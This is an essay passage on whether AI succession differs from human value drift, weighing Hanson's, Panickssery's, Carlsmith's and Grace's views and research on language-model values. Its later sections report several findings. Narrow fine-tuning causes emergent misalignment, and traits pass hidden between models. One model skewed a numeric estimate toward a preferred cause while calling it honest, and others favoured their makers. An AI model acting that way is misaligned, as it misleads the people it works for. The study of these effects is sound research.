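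To explain why bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Whether humans or robots write the music makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it may matter to us. Sauchelli replies that a feeling of kinship needs a strong reason behind it before it can justify one policy over another. This may ask too much, since parents prefer their own children to cleverer ones without basing the preference on a deeper reason.

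### Endorsement and the llamas

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery (2025) bases her case against succession on a preference. She would not sterilise or kill her family to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she rejects doing the same to humanity. But she accepts extremely gradual improvement if each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, so that nobody is "being 'replaced' at any particular instant".

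Her model for this is our evolution from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with chimps). She contrasts it with a world in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

Most people will feel that the chimps have a complaint. But the llama case differs from evolution in several ways, and it helps to change them one at a time. If the chimps had brought the llamas up and taught them everything they knew, the llamas would resemble Hanson's mind children. If the chimps had preferred the llamas' company and stopped having young, the story would be scenario 4. Each change weakens the complaint, and much of its force came from the sterilisation.

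Panickssery discusses two further cases that narrow down what she cares about. In one, a computer simulates her uploaded family and their evolution at enormous speed, and their descendants then leave the simulation and repopulate the world. She says this might be fine if everyone in between had lived a full life, because she values her children apart from any grandchildren. In the other, she edits herself gene by gene into her own remote descendant. She is uncertain but leans towards accepting this if she can reflect on and endorse each step. So she doesn't object to speed itself, or even to leaving biology behind, as long as every life in the line of descent counts and every step has approval.

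Even if every generation approves of the next, the first might completely reject the last, because small changes in values accumulate. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of what its parents cared about, and the parents approve because that is close enough. After 14 generations, less than half of the original values would remain, and after 60 generations, or about 1,500 years, less than 5% would.

A shorter chain could lead to scenario 4. Parents give their children AI companions because the children are happier with them. The children grow up preferring AI company to human company and have few children of their own. Those few would rather bring up young AIs than babies, and the last human dies of old age among AI friends. Each generation welcomed the next step, but the parents who bought the first companions would have been horrified by the outcome. Panickssery could reply that the AIs did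 not come from the last humans in the way that children do. Her objection would then depend on biological descent, since people endorsed every step.

One reader of her post had gone through a series of changes that failed the endorsement test. The changes, which took place between 2010 and 2025, would have horrified the reader's earlier self, who fought them for months, but the later self fully endorses them. Nobody would say that the person of 2010 had been replaced, so a person can continue without endorsing the next stage. Approval afterwards also proves little, because a victim of brainwashing may give it just as sincerely. Evolution fails a strict version of the test too, since none of our ancestors considered the next stage and approved it.

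Requiring the first generation to approve of the entire path is too strict, since many of our own ancestors would probably have vetoed us. A more reasonable condition is that people at each stage understand where the path is likely to lead and can still turn back. The chimps had no such power over the llamas. Even then, members of a generation rarely all agree. Another reader suggests that most people might come to regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. Panickssery could then be on the losing side of a change that her generation as a whole endorsed. Endorsement seems a better test of whether a transition treats people fairly than of whether humanity has continued.

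### The six scenarios compared

The table applies the five meanings to each scenario after the change has taken place. "Disputed" means the answer depends on a contested theory or on details the scenario leaves open. In scenario 2, for example, living people survive only if a person can survive a scan that destroys the brain. The dispute over lineage in scenarios 4 to 6 is about whether AIs can be descendants. In scenario 6, the AIs may keep our science as a tool, but they don't care about anything we care about for its own sake. The species survives in scenario 1 because a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, though it could undergo pseudoextinction over millions of years.

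| Scenario | Living people survive | The species survives | The lineage survives | Culture or values survive | Each stage endorses the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| 2. Emulations outnumber biological people | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| 3. AIs run the economy, humans are a secure minority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
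| 4. AIs run the economy, humans die out peacefully | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| 5. AIs with human values kill the humans | No | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
| 6. AIs with alien aims kill the humans | No | No | Disputed | No | No |

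## How much human values would change without AI

Hanson thinks that even in Scenario 1, in which nobody builds advanced AI, our biological descendants will want things that we would find strange or repugnant, and will have the power to get them.

### Hanson's baseline argument

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints Hanson's reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, which starts from three long trends. Humanity's total power has grown. That growth has sped up, mostly in a few big jumps, from primates to humans to farmers to industry. Values have also changed, and faster when power grew faster. Since lifespans have not become shorter, people now see more change in a lifetime than they once did. Older people therefore share the world with younger people who are more powerful and want different things.

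Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that machines better than us at manufacturing, science and strategy might destroy what we value, including us, unless someone programmed them to preserve it. Hanson reprints the warning with "descendants" in place of the machines, and it still makes sense. He concludes that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or "biological meat", because the danger comes from their greater power and different values. However, a warning can make sense for both groups without being equally likely to come true for both.

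By 2023 Hanson had reduced the argument to three assumptions. First, different upbringings can give people very different values. Second, cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly followed technology and the economy. Third, that pace will rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. He concludes that our human descendants will soon be "unaligned" with us, the usual term for an AI whose aims differ from those its makers wanted. Some of us may live to be the weaker party in a conflict with them. Hanson hopes that people who have become obsolete could retire and live off their investments, but he thinks this is far from certain if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

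In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) applied the argument to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, the book argues that you can learn little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson objects that this would "prove way too much", because selection and upbringing shape people much as training shapes AIs. By the same reasoning, whenever most of our descendants change and a few do not, we should expect the majority to kill the rest, which hardly anyone believes about their great-grandchildren.

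The objection works only if upbringing leaves a child's values as open as training leaves an AI's. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA. If they are right, much of what children will value is settled at birth, and the book's argument doesn't extend to them.

In the most recent version, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson (2026) argues from history. Descendants have repeatedly become strong enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and the descendants' values have changed even when the ancestors disapproved. The ancestors still made great sacrifices for them. Hanson expects AIs to continue the pattern.

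These texts claim that human values would eventually change as much without AI as with it. They also claim that, even without AI, values would soon change much faster than they do now, though Hanson adds that AI might speed up the change further. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second.

### Sixty-seven doublings

Suppose that values change by a fixed amount each time the world economy doubles. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so it would double about 67 times in 1,000 years. If AI cut the doubling time to three months, 67 doublings would take about 17 years, so a child born at the start would see as much change in values by age 17 as would otherwise take 1,000 years.

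The three-month figure is an illustration, but it is close to what Hanson expects, since a fifty-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to just under four months. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as a series of growth modes. In his preferred model, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. If the next jump in speed is as large as one of the earlier ones, the doubling time falls to between one and three weeks. A simpler version of the model gives a range of 18 days to four years.

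A forecast based on so few jumps is weak. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that examined the case for explosive growth, notes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900 and that even 30% a year would be far outside the observed range. A three-month doubling time means growth of 1,500% a year. But Open Philanthropy also argues that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another acceleration, because growth has sped up greatly over history.

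It is also unclear what would cause the acceleration if nobody built AI. Hanson observes that in the last thousand years people have hardly increased how fast the human population can grow, whereas AIs could multiply very fast. So the best reason to expect three-month doublings is AI itself, and that makes the claim about speed hard to defend for scenario 1.

The claim about distance is stronger. Sixty-seven doublings would multiply the economy by more than a hundred billion billion, and it might run out of resources long before that. But an AI economy would face the same limits, so both paths might contain the same number of doublings, with AI only getting through them sooner.

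How far values would move depends on how the changes add up. In Hanson's model, world output doubled between seven and eight times over the farming age. The table compares eight doublings with 67 under three rules for adding up the changes. One step is the change from one doubling, and the distances for the two random rules are typical values (root mean squares).

| How the steps add up | Distance after 8 doublings | Distance after 67 doublings |
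|---|---|---|
| Every step goes the same way | 8 steps | 67 steps |
| Each step goes in a random direction | 2.8 steps | 8.2 steps |
| Random steps, but each doubling first undoes a tenth of the distance so far | 2.1 steps | 2.3 steps |

If every doubling moves values in the same direction, the next thousand years would change them about eight times as much as the farming age did. If something keeps pulling values back, eight doublings would cover nearly all the distance values will ever move. The pull's size, a tenth, is arbitrary, but any steady pull has a similar effect. We can therefore use the number of doublings to estimate how much AI might compress the change into less time, but not to determine whether the change has a limit.

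Hanson also writes that he is not sure why he should care about clock time rather than the rate of events that the creatures involved experience. This seems right for someone judging the far future from outside, because values that are bad in the year 3026 are no worse for having arrived in 2043.

Clock time matters a lot to people living through the change, because their lives last a certain number of years. An 80-year life covers less than a tenth of an economic doubling at the farming pace, about five doublings at today's pace, and 320 if the economy doubles every three months. Hanson's own 2012 argument relies on this, since generations come into sharper conflict only because lives don't shorten as change speeds up. People also need years to notice that something is going wrong, argue about it and change their laws.

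In 2023 Hanson discussed his view in recorded conversations with three people who worry about AI to different degrees. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased and shortened them in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, so the wording is mostly Lantz's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that people could accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually led somewhere very different. A sudden takeover worried him much more, partly because people would have little chance to influence whatever replaced them. When the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked Hanson who he meant by "we", Hanson said he meant whoever dominated the economy. He later told Mowshowitz that the economy could double every year and "we" would still be adapting. If AIs dominate the economy, their ability to adapt should do little to reassure humans who can't keep up.

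### What has changed, and why

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, gives Hanson some of his best evidence. Most people today approve of democracy and gender equality and disapprove of violence and unequal wealth. According to Morris, most people in the 10,000 years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite. He attributes such changes to how a society gets its energy. As RSA's *How Human Values Evolve* (2016) summarises the theory, small bands of foragers valued equality but were ready to settle problems violently. Larger farming societies did best with people who accepted hierarchy and avoided conflict. Societies that burn fossil fuels have moved back towards equality and even further from violence.

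Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, a review of the book, explains how the selection works without anyone having to win an argument about equality. Foragers move around and can't accumulate much, and anyone pushed too far by a bully can leave and camp elsewhere. Farmers have to stay with their fields and divide up the work, so the farming societies that learned to respect rank grew richer and won more wars. Industry then favored societies that let people act on their own initiative.

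The theory supports Hanson's claim that values follow the economy, but it also describes a reversal. On equality, a modern office worker may be closer to a forager than to a medieval lord. Hanson agrees that this has happened. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told the AI researcher Katja Grace that wealth has let people return to forager ways at home, with more travel, art and promiscuity, while they submit to farmer-style authority at work. Values that go back and forth may not end up far from where they started, even after many doublings.

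Ranalli criticizes Morris's theory for leaving out herding peoples, whose codes of honour and toughness shaped the ruling classes of Egypt, China and India. As a result, farming societies often had two sets of values, one for warriors and one for peasants. Ranalli also rejects the claim that farming made slavery necessary, since many farming societies did without it. The Humanist's review of Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* suggests that his slogan "each age gets the thought it needs" may be a tautology. If the only evidence that an age needed a value is that people held it, no discovery could count against the slogan.

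Survey evidence covers a much shorter period. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics since 1981, which is only about three doublings at today's pace. In 2000 the social scientists Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported that as countries developed economically, their people moved away from absolute norms and towards tolerance, trust and participation. But the values of countries with Protestant, Catholic, Islamic and Confucian histories still differed after allowing for wealth. Economic development does seem to change values, but the influence of older traditions lasts a long time.

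Some moral judgements turn up almost everywhere. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. They reported in 2019 that 961 of the 962 judgements they found were favourable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that culture can make people value anything at all.

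This agreement doesn't show that the values are permanent. People in all 60 societies had human brains, but they also all raised children and depended on their neighbours. If the brain explains the agreement, it will last as long as brains like ours do. If living conditions explain it, it could disappear once nobody needs neighbours. The rules are also very general. A rule about helping your group is consistent with killing the people in the next valley, so two societies can share it and still find each other's behaviour appalling.

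### Core values and instrumental ones

Grace replies to Hanson that much of what changes was never a core value. Instrumental values, the things people want only as means, change with circumstances. She thinks more basic values, such as the experience of happiness, are more stable. For example, she would be content for her tastes in food to change, but would not want to lose the more basic preference for eating food she likes.

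Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, which summarises a talk by Hanson, draws a distinction that supports her. Ordinary decision theory treats values as fixed, while beliefs change as you learn more. But when people talk about their values, they often mean something less stable, such as the symbols a faction rallies around. Much of the evidence from Morris and the surveys concerns attitudes to things like rank, religion and violence. These attitudes could change a lot without any change in what people ultimately want.

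Hanson replies that happiness is not a constant, since he thinks ancient people cared much less about it than we do. He also doubts that we know which of our values are the core ones. Grace was worried about AIs that only want to make a profit, and suggested that people want profit so that others will like them. Hanson answered that people might equally want to be liked so that they can make a profit, and that most of us can't tell which is true of ourselves.

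Hanson also asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters. You may not mind if a song disappears as long as hip hop survives, or if hip hop disappears as long as music survives. You might even give up music if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that let them show skill. Hanson sees no principle that tells us where to stop. Grace thinks we should preserve whatever we actually value. Her view needs an exact stopping place less than Hanson suggests, because someone who can't say which kinds of music matter can still be sure that a universe with nobody to enjoy anything is a loss.

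Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after a period of shock, would see a lot of good in our world, and that most would come to accept most of our values on reflection, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson listed changes they might not accept: we have stopped worshipping their gods and honouring their family lines, we talk back to our elders, we indulge ourselves, and we put romance before duty to the family.

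Mowshowitz replied that many of the old rules had been needed for prosperity and social order, and that much ancient religion was a kind of trade. If people worshipped Apollo in return for his help, they could stop once they learned he gave none. Hanson objected that people don't think of marriage, family or war as mere tools.

Both could be right about different Greeks. Suppose we could convince a farmer that sacrificing a goat has no effect on his harvest. If he then stops, the sacrifice was a means to a good harvest. If he continues because he thinks the god deserves it, he values the worship for its own sake, and our world has lost something he cared about. We can't run this test on people who have died, so we can't tell from historical changes in behaviour how much core values have changed.

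Mowshowitz also said that he would not be especially happy with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, but would mostly be fine with it. He therefore thinks a world can be worth having even if 4,000 years of change separate its values from ours. Hanson asked whether we should then expect most random futures to be good as well. Mowshowitz thought not, because he believes the values of ancient China are acceptable due to features of biological humans. A reader of Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly points to things that people share across cultures, such as children's laughter, dancing, stories and a good meal.

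This is one person's judgement about one old civilisation, and Mowshowitz allowed that some past cultures might fail the test. But it shows that Hanson can't establish that human descendants are as worrying as AIs by listing many changes in values that we could live with. He has to show that their values would change into ones we couldn't live with. Whether AI values would go further than human ones is a separate question, which depends on what AI systems inherit from people.

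### Would the Greeks be glad?

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what would follow if Hanson is right that human values, left alone, would drift until the future was worthless by our standards. He thinks Hanson may exaggerate how horrified ancient people would be by us, but he grants the drift for the sake of argument. If you care about the future having value, he writes, "what follows is a need to exert more control". Learning that drift in human values is as dangerous as AI is no reason to worry less about AI.

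Many people find Hanson's reply persuasive. In Lantz's paraphrase of what Hanson told Mowshowitz, we are here only because our ancestors did not know how strange things would get and did not join together to stop it. Since we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix the future to suit themselves, we should not fix our descendants' future to suit ourselves.

Carlsmith thinks our gladness proves very little, because almost any other successors would have been just as glad, as with the cynodonts. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad we hadn't interfered. He suggests asking instead whether the Greeks themselves would, on reflection, be glad they didn't make our values more Greek.

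Aristotle defended slavery. On one traditional view, he would agree with us if we could explain to him why nobody is by nature another person's property. If he had prevented abolition, he would therefore have made a mistake by his own standards. On this view, the ancient Greeks have reason to be glad that later generations abolished slavery, and we have reason to let our descendants go on learning.

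Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks argument does little to change values and people mostly go along with a world that technology and competition have changed. If so, the Greeks might still be horrified after hearing all our reasons. The lesson we should draw from their example would then be to leave our descendants alone even though we too would be horrified on reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

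There is a middle position between these extremes. Ranalli argues, against Morris, that values also help cause economic change, and that the egalitarian ideas of the Reformation and the Enlightenment came before industrial society and hastened it. Even if factories made equality useful, the arguments for it could still be good. Whether Aristotle would accept those arguments depends on how good they are, regardless of what first made them popular. Some changes in values would then pass Carlsmith's test and others would fail, and we would have reason to resist only those that fail.

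### "Value totalitarianism"

Hanson's remaining answer, in the 2012 reply, compares controlling values to political totalitarianism. He defines political totalitarians as central powers that try to prevent unwanted political change by controlling social institutions in detail. Value totalitarians, by analogy, try to prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything that affects values. He says they would also sacrifice growth until they were sure of that control.

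Hanson applies the label "value totalitarianism" to Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wanted to slow the development of more capable AI until someone had worked out how to give it a stable and desirable goal. He doubts that the plan could work, because either every team building AI would have to agree to use good values, or the first team to succeed would have to use them and then stop all the others. He fears the concentration of power this requires, but concedes that value totalitarianism is worth considering as one possible response. The person who reposted the reply is confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject Hanson's description of them.

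In the conversation with Grace, Hanson said his greatest fear is that humanity will become so afraid of what its descendants might turn into that it sets up worldwide control, never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. He would rather have descendants who spread across the galaxies, even if they are very weird by our standards.

The charge of totalitarianism is stronger against some kinds of control than others. Keeping values fixed for thousands of years among competing groups would require permanently supervising everyone, and Hanson is right to find that alarming. Choosing an AI's initial values requires much less control. Carlsmith compares it to diverting a rolling boulder from a button that would create one mind to a button that creates another, which brainwashes neither mind. He adds that today's AI training does not create a mind from scratch in this way, so brainwashing is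 a more serious worry there. He also wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, which a value totalitarian would not allow.

Another reader of Grace's post accepts Hanson's point that values will drift even in a society without AI, and hopes that people will eventually learn to judge which changes are good. The reader would delay large changes until then, since people with a billion years ahead of them can take more than ten years to think. Hanson doubts that waiting would help. He told Grace that if people in 1960 had spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any more, they probably wouldn't have learned much, because we often have to do things to learn about them.

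His example leaves out a difficulty specific to values. After a bad change in values, the people who might correct it no longer think anything went wrong, whereas the users of a bad computer in 1960 could see that it was bad and build a better one.

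## How much AI systems take over from people

Even if human values would drift a long way without AI, the values of AI systems might start further from ours or drift further. Hanson expects them to start close to ours. In the Quillette essay, he says people are now teaching AIs to express and value awe, laughter, love, friendship, art, music, markets, law, democracy, inquiry and liberty. We do this because we want AIs that can live and work among us, and he expects those AIs to pass on the same traits when they help build better ones.

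Some items on this list are easier to pass on to AI than others. An AI could carry on our markets just by copying what people do, but to carry on love it would also have to care about someone. How much of each an AI takes on depends on how developers, customers and other AIs shape it.

### Four routes from people to AI systems

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of which people wrote. To continue a sermon or a murderer's confession in a novel, the model has to learn a great deal about what people value. It learns the murderer's values as well as the preacher's and can imitate either, so at this stage it need not have a single set of values of its own.

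People then grade the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they liked more common. This copies the graders' opinions about good behaviour. But an answer that comes from concern for the user gets the same grade as an equally good one from a system that only seeks approval. Training might still produce concern, if that is the easiest way to give good answers, but no one can tell from the grades whether it has.

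Customers then choose among the finished systems. Hanson thinks people will design and select AIs to think and act roughly as humans do, so that they fit jobs and social roles made for humans. Carlsmith objects that an AI can fit into the human economy without having values like ours. A firm that uses an AI bookkeeper learns whether the accounts balance, but not what the AI would do if it controlled vast resources. Carlsmith also doubts that the laws and customs that now protect people from murder would still restrain AIs that held most of the hard power.

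Customers may select against human traits in AI systems. A bookkeeper gets bored, falls in love and leaves work early to look after a sick child. Few firms would pay extra for software that did these things, although they matter more in most people's lives than bookkeeping does. Some people will pay for an affectionate AI companion, but they too choose a product for what it does.

The last route is from AIs to later AIs, when one system writes or grades the material that trains another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a case that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, which never mentioned cats. The second model sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

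The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of retraining that saves computing power by adjusting only a small set of numbers added to the model. If that is right, other training methods may not pass traits on in this way. The cat-loving AIs still show that an AI can pass on a trait that nobody would find by reading the training material. Hanson's argument depends on AIs passing on love and liberty, but they might pass on accidental quirks just as readily.

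### Sucralose, peacocks and poetry

In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares use a comparison with evolution to argue that training reveals little about what an AI will later want. Evolution favoured ancestors who got enough calories and had children. Someone who knew only this could hardly have predicted that people would enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, or sex with contraception. While humans were evolving, sweetness came with calories and sex led to children, so people who liked sweetness and sex tended to get calories and have children. Once people learned to separate them, many turned out to want sweetness and sex even without the calories and children.

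Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that obeys people while it is weak may care only about something that went along with obedience during training. Once powerful, it could produce that thing, "its own sucralose version of subservience", without the obedience. They don't expect the result to include happy people. They write that few alien species, if they could arrange things as they liked, would want every home to contain a large prime number of stones, and they think a future full of happy, free people would seem just as arbitrary to most AIs.

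Hanson suspects that joy is common among possible minds. He also thinks that training probably tells us something about what a mind will want later, and that people can probably keep influencing it after the start. They could watch what AIs do over a long period and reward the behaviour they like. Evolution, by contrast, could not look ahead and fix the human taste for sweetness before anyone invented sucralose. But people can correct only the faults they notice, and an AI might behave well until it had the power to do otherwise.

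Falk Lieder, replying to a repost of Hanson's essay, argues that the human examples were predictable. Any mind with limited resources needs quick ways to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding food. These detectors check only a few features, so a new stimulus with those features will set them off even when the useful thing is missing. Lieder thinks we could predict similar failures in AI systems and prevent them, or keep the systems away from situations that cause them, much as we outlaw addictive drugs that imitate the brain's own signals.

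Erich Grunewald replies that Lieder's theory explains ice cream better than it explains the peacock's tail. His other examples of things it explains poorly are poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism, sport and philosophy, which he says nobody could have predicted from natural selection and a list of human needs. He says we may be able to predict from the theory that an AI's wants will depart from its training, but not what many of those wants will be.

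Grunewald seems right about this, and his list suggests a further problem. Poetry and comedy are among the best things in human life by our own standards, although nothing selected for them directly. An AI might develop interests just as remote from its training, but we would have no particular reason to like them. Our biological descendants, by contrast, would inherit brains like ours, so they would probably share our sweet tooth and at least some of our sense of humour.

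### Bad financial advice

Training can change a model's behavior more widely than its makers might expect. Emergent misalignment is a small example in today's models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as narrow retraining that makes a model's conduct worse across a broad but uneven range of other questions. Retraining on insecure computer code or risky financial material can have this effect.

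*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that none of the answers Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave on a test counted as misaligned at first, but 40.7% did after researchers retrained it on risky financial data. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Bad investment advice probably wouldn't change a person this much.

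The researchers then pushed the retrained model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty in the original model. Its honesty score rose above the original level, to between 74.6% and 79.4%, although more than 20% of its answers on the first test were still misaligned. The retraining had changed how often the model behaved honestly, but apparently had not destroyed its way of representing honesty. A system can therefore carry a good deal of information about a human value without reliably acting on it.

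Zhang and colleagues predicted some of the damage by using a model's internal activity before the narrow training to estimate how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This gives Lieder some support, but predicting answers on a test is much easier than predicting what a far more powerful system would do if it could act freely.

### Do the models' choices add up to values?

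If AI systems have taken on human values, their choices should show it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in reverse order, then tried to fit a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it.

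Because answers vary, each utility has an average and a variance. To predict a choice between two outcomes, the researchers divide the difference between their average utilities by the square root of the summed variances, and use a normal distribution to convert the result to a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

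This method was better at predicting the choices of more capable models. The largest models had a less than 1% chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to the large overlap in their training text. But people wouldn't endorse all of these shared utilities. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny favouring one country's people over another's.

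Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of an outcome, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model that prefers one version to a statement should also prefer every more attractive version to it. Similarly, someone who would rather have a new hospital than a new park should still choose the hospital if it gets better doctors. Across 100 such sets and 16 model configurations, the models' choices followed this rule for all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases on average. Yet when choosing between the versions themselves, the models picked the more attractive one about 97% of the time.

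The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, and people might fail it too. Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini in 54.1%. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, while a version with further training scored 79.5%. Ajayi and colleagues had to measure the version trained only on text prediction differently, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that this training gives a model many people's values without a settled set of its own. Religion and personal freedom were among the weakest subjects, and people disagree most about these in writing, so the models may be reproducing that disagreement.

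A model with coherent preferences might not act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured the preferences of seven models, then gave the models tasks such as writing essays and translating. The models were promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models, which did not see the promise, judged the work. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so they were able to do better work.

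*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when answering one-off questions than when choosing moves in strategic games. An AI may therefore learn to answer questions as a generous person would without learning to be generous.

Other experiments found that a model's preferences affect its work even when the user would not want them to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause would get it otherwise. In one run, the donation would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered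 its estimate in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly describing it as honest.

Claude models also gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. In another task, AI agents graded texts that all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different ones. All the agents gave higher marks to texts labelled with the names of more capable models. Betley and colleagues stress that many of the biases are small, and they don't assume that a model that favours its maker in one setting will do so everywhere.

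The results may conflict because these experiments measured different kinds of preference. Zhou and Ackerman mostly offered models outcomes that nobody had trained them to pursue, such as saving lives in one country or another. When success would instead benefit a harmful cause, the models did worse work, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached. Developers do train models to avoid harm and support good causes, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers both Claude's moral values and its relationship with the company. Perhaps what developers deliberately teach affects conduct more than what models pick up by accident. That would support Hanson's case for closeness, but the giraffe answers show that an AI can learn to favour good causes and still mislead the person it works for.

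### A very helpful sort of person

Real conversations show which values the training brings out most. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts, and used Claude models to identify the values in them. They found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). The most common value among users was authenticity, at 3.8%.

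The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues included values that Claude's answers implied, but counted users' values only when users stated them. They also define a value as a consideration that appears to influence an answer, and say that conversations can't fully reveal what lies behind the answers. Still, these are the values of a good assistant. A person who cared about helpfulness and professionalism above everything else would worry their friends. Claude expresses love of family and artistic ambition when the subject comes up, but a person would bring them up unasked.

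Questionnaires designed for people put AI systems inside the human range, though in a small part of it:

- *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The values behind their choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, while 47 human participants differed a great deal in their values.
- *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with representative samples of people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People in every country disagreed widely. The models mostly favoured secular values and self-expression, although some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.
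- *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) placed models and people on the same map of values. The models sat close together at the edge of the human range and varied less than any human population.

On this evidence, the average AI system is closer to an open-minded, secular person of today than many living people are, and probably closer than most of our ancestors were. Hanson could fairly say that AI values have started near ours. But a questionnaire written for humans offers only human answers, so a paperclip maximizer that had read enough would answer as a thoughtful graduate does and also land in the middle of the map.

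### The range of possible minds

Today's systems resemble each other because a few companies train them in similar ways on much the same text. Future systems need not stay this similar. Hanson welcomes their spread into more of "mind space", but his critics worry about it. Human cultures have produced monks, warriors and accountants, but all of them had human brains, felt pain and hunger, and depended on others as children. These shared traits limit what human descendants are likely to care about, however fast their cultures change, whereas an AI has such limits only if its makers build them in.

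Hanson replies that he sees much less difference here than his critics do, because human culture makes people's desires quite pliable. People have certainly held values terrible enough to make a human future frightening. But human values can vary only as far as human brains allow, unless people learn to redesign their brains, which could happen even without AI. Judging by the retrained Llama model, developers can also change an AI's conduct more easily and quickly than any culture changes a person's.

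Hanson's argument depends less on how far our descendants' values typically end up from ours than on the chance that they end up extremely far away. Suppose human descendants are certain to end up 3 units from our values, on a scale where anything beyond 10 is worthless by our standards, while AIs have a 90% chance of ending up 1 unit away and a 10% chance of ending up 20 units away. The average distance for AIs is 2.9 units, slightly less than for humans, but only the AIs could leave a worthless future. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can accept all the evidence that AI values start close to ours and still fear AI descendants more than human ones.

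The extreme outcome is harder to rule out because AI systems today are similar to one another. Human descendants would disagree, as people always have, so if some came to value something dreadful, others would probably object. But if shared text and similar training have left the same hidden flaw in nearly every AI system, there may be no AIs with different values to oppose it.

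## Why similar selection pressures might produce similar behaviour

AI systems' initial values would matter less if competition later pushed every lineage towards the same behaviour. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) asked whether evolutionary pressures would change what our descendants want, a question he later answered in an exchange about aliens.

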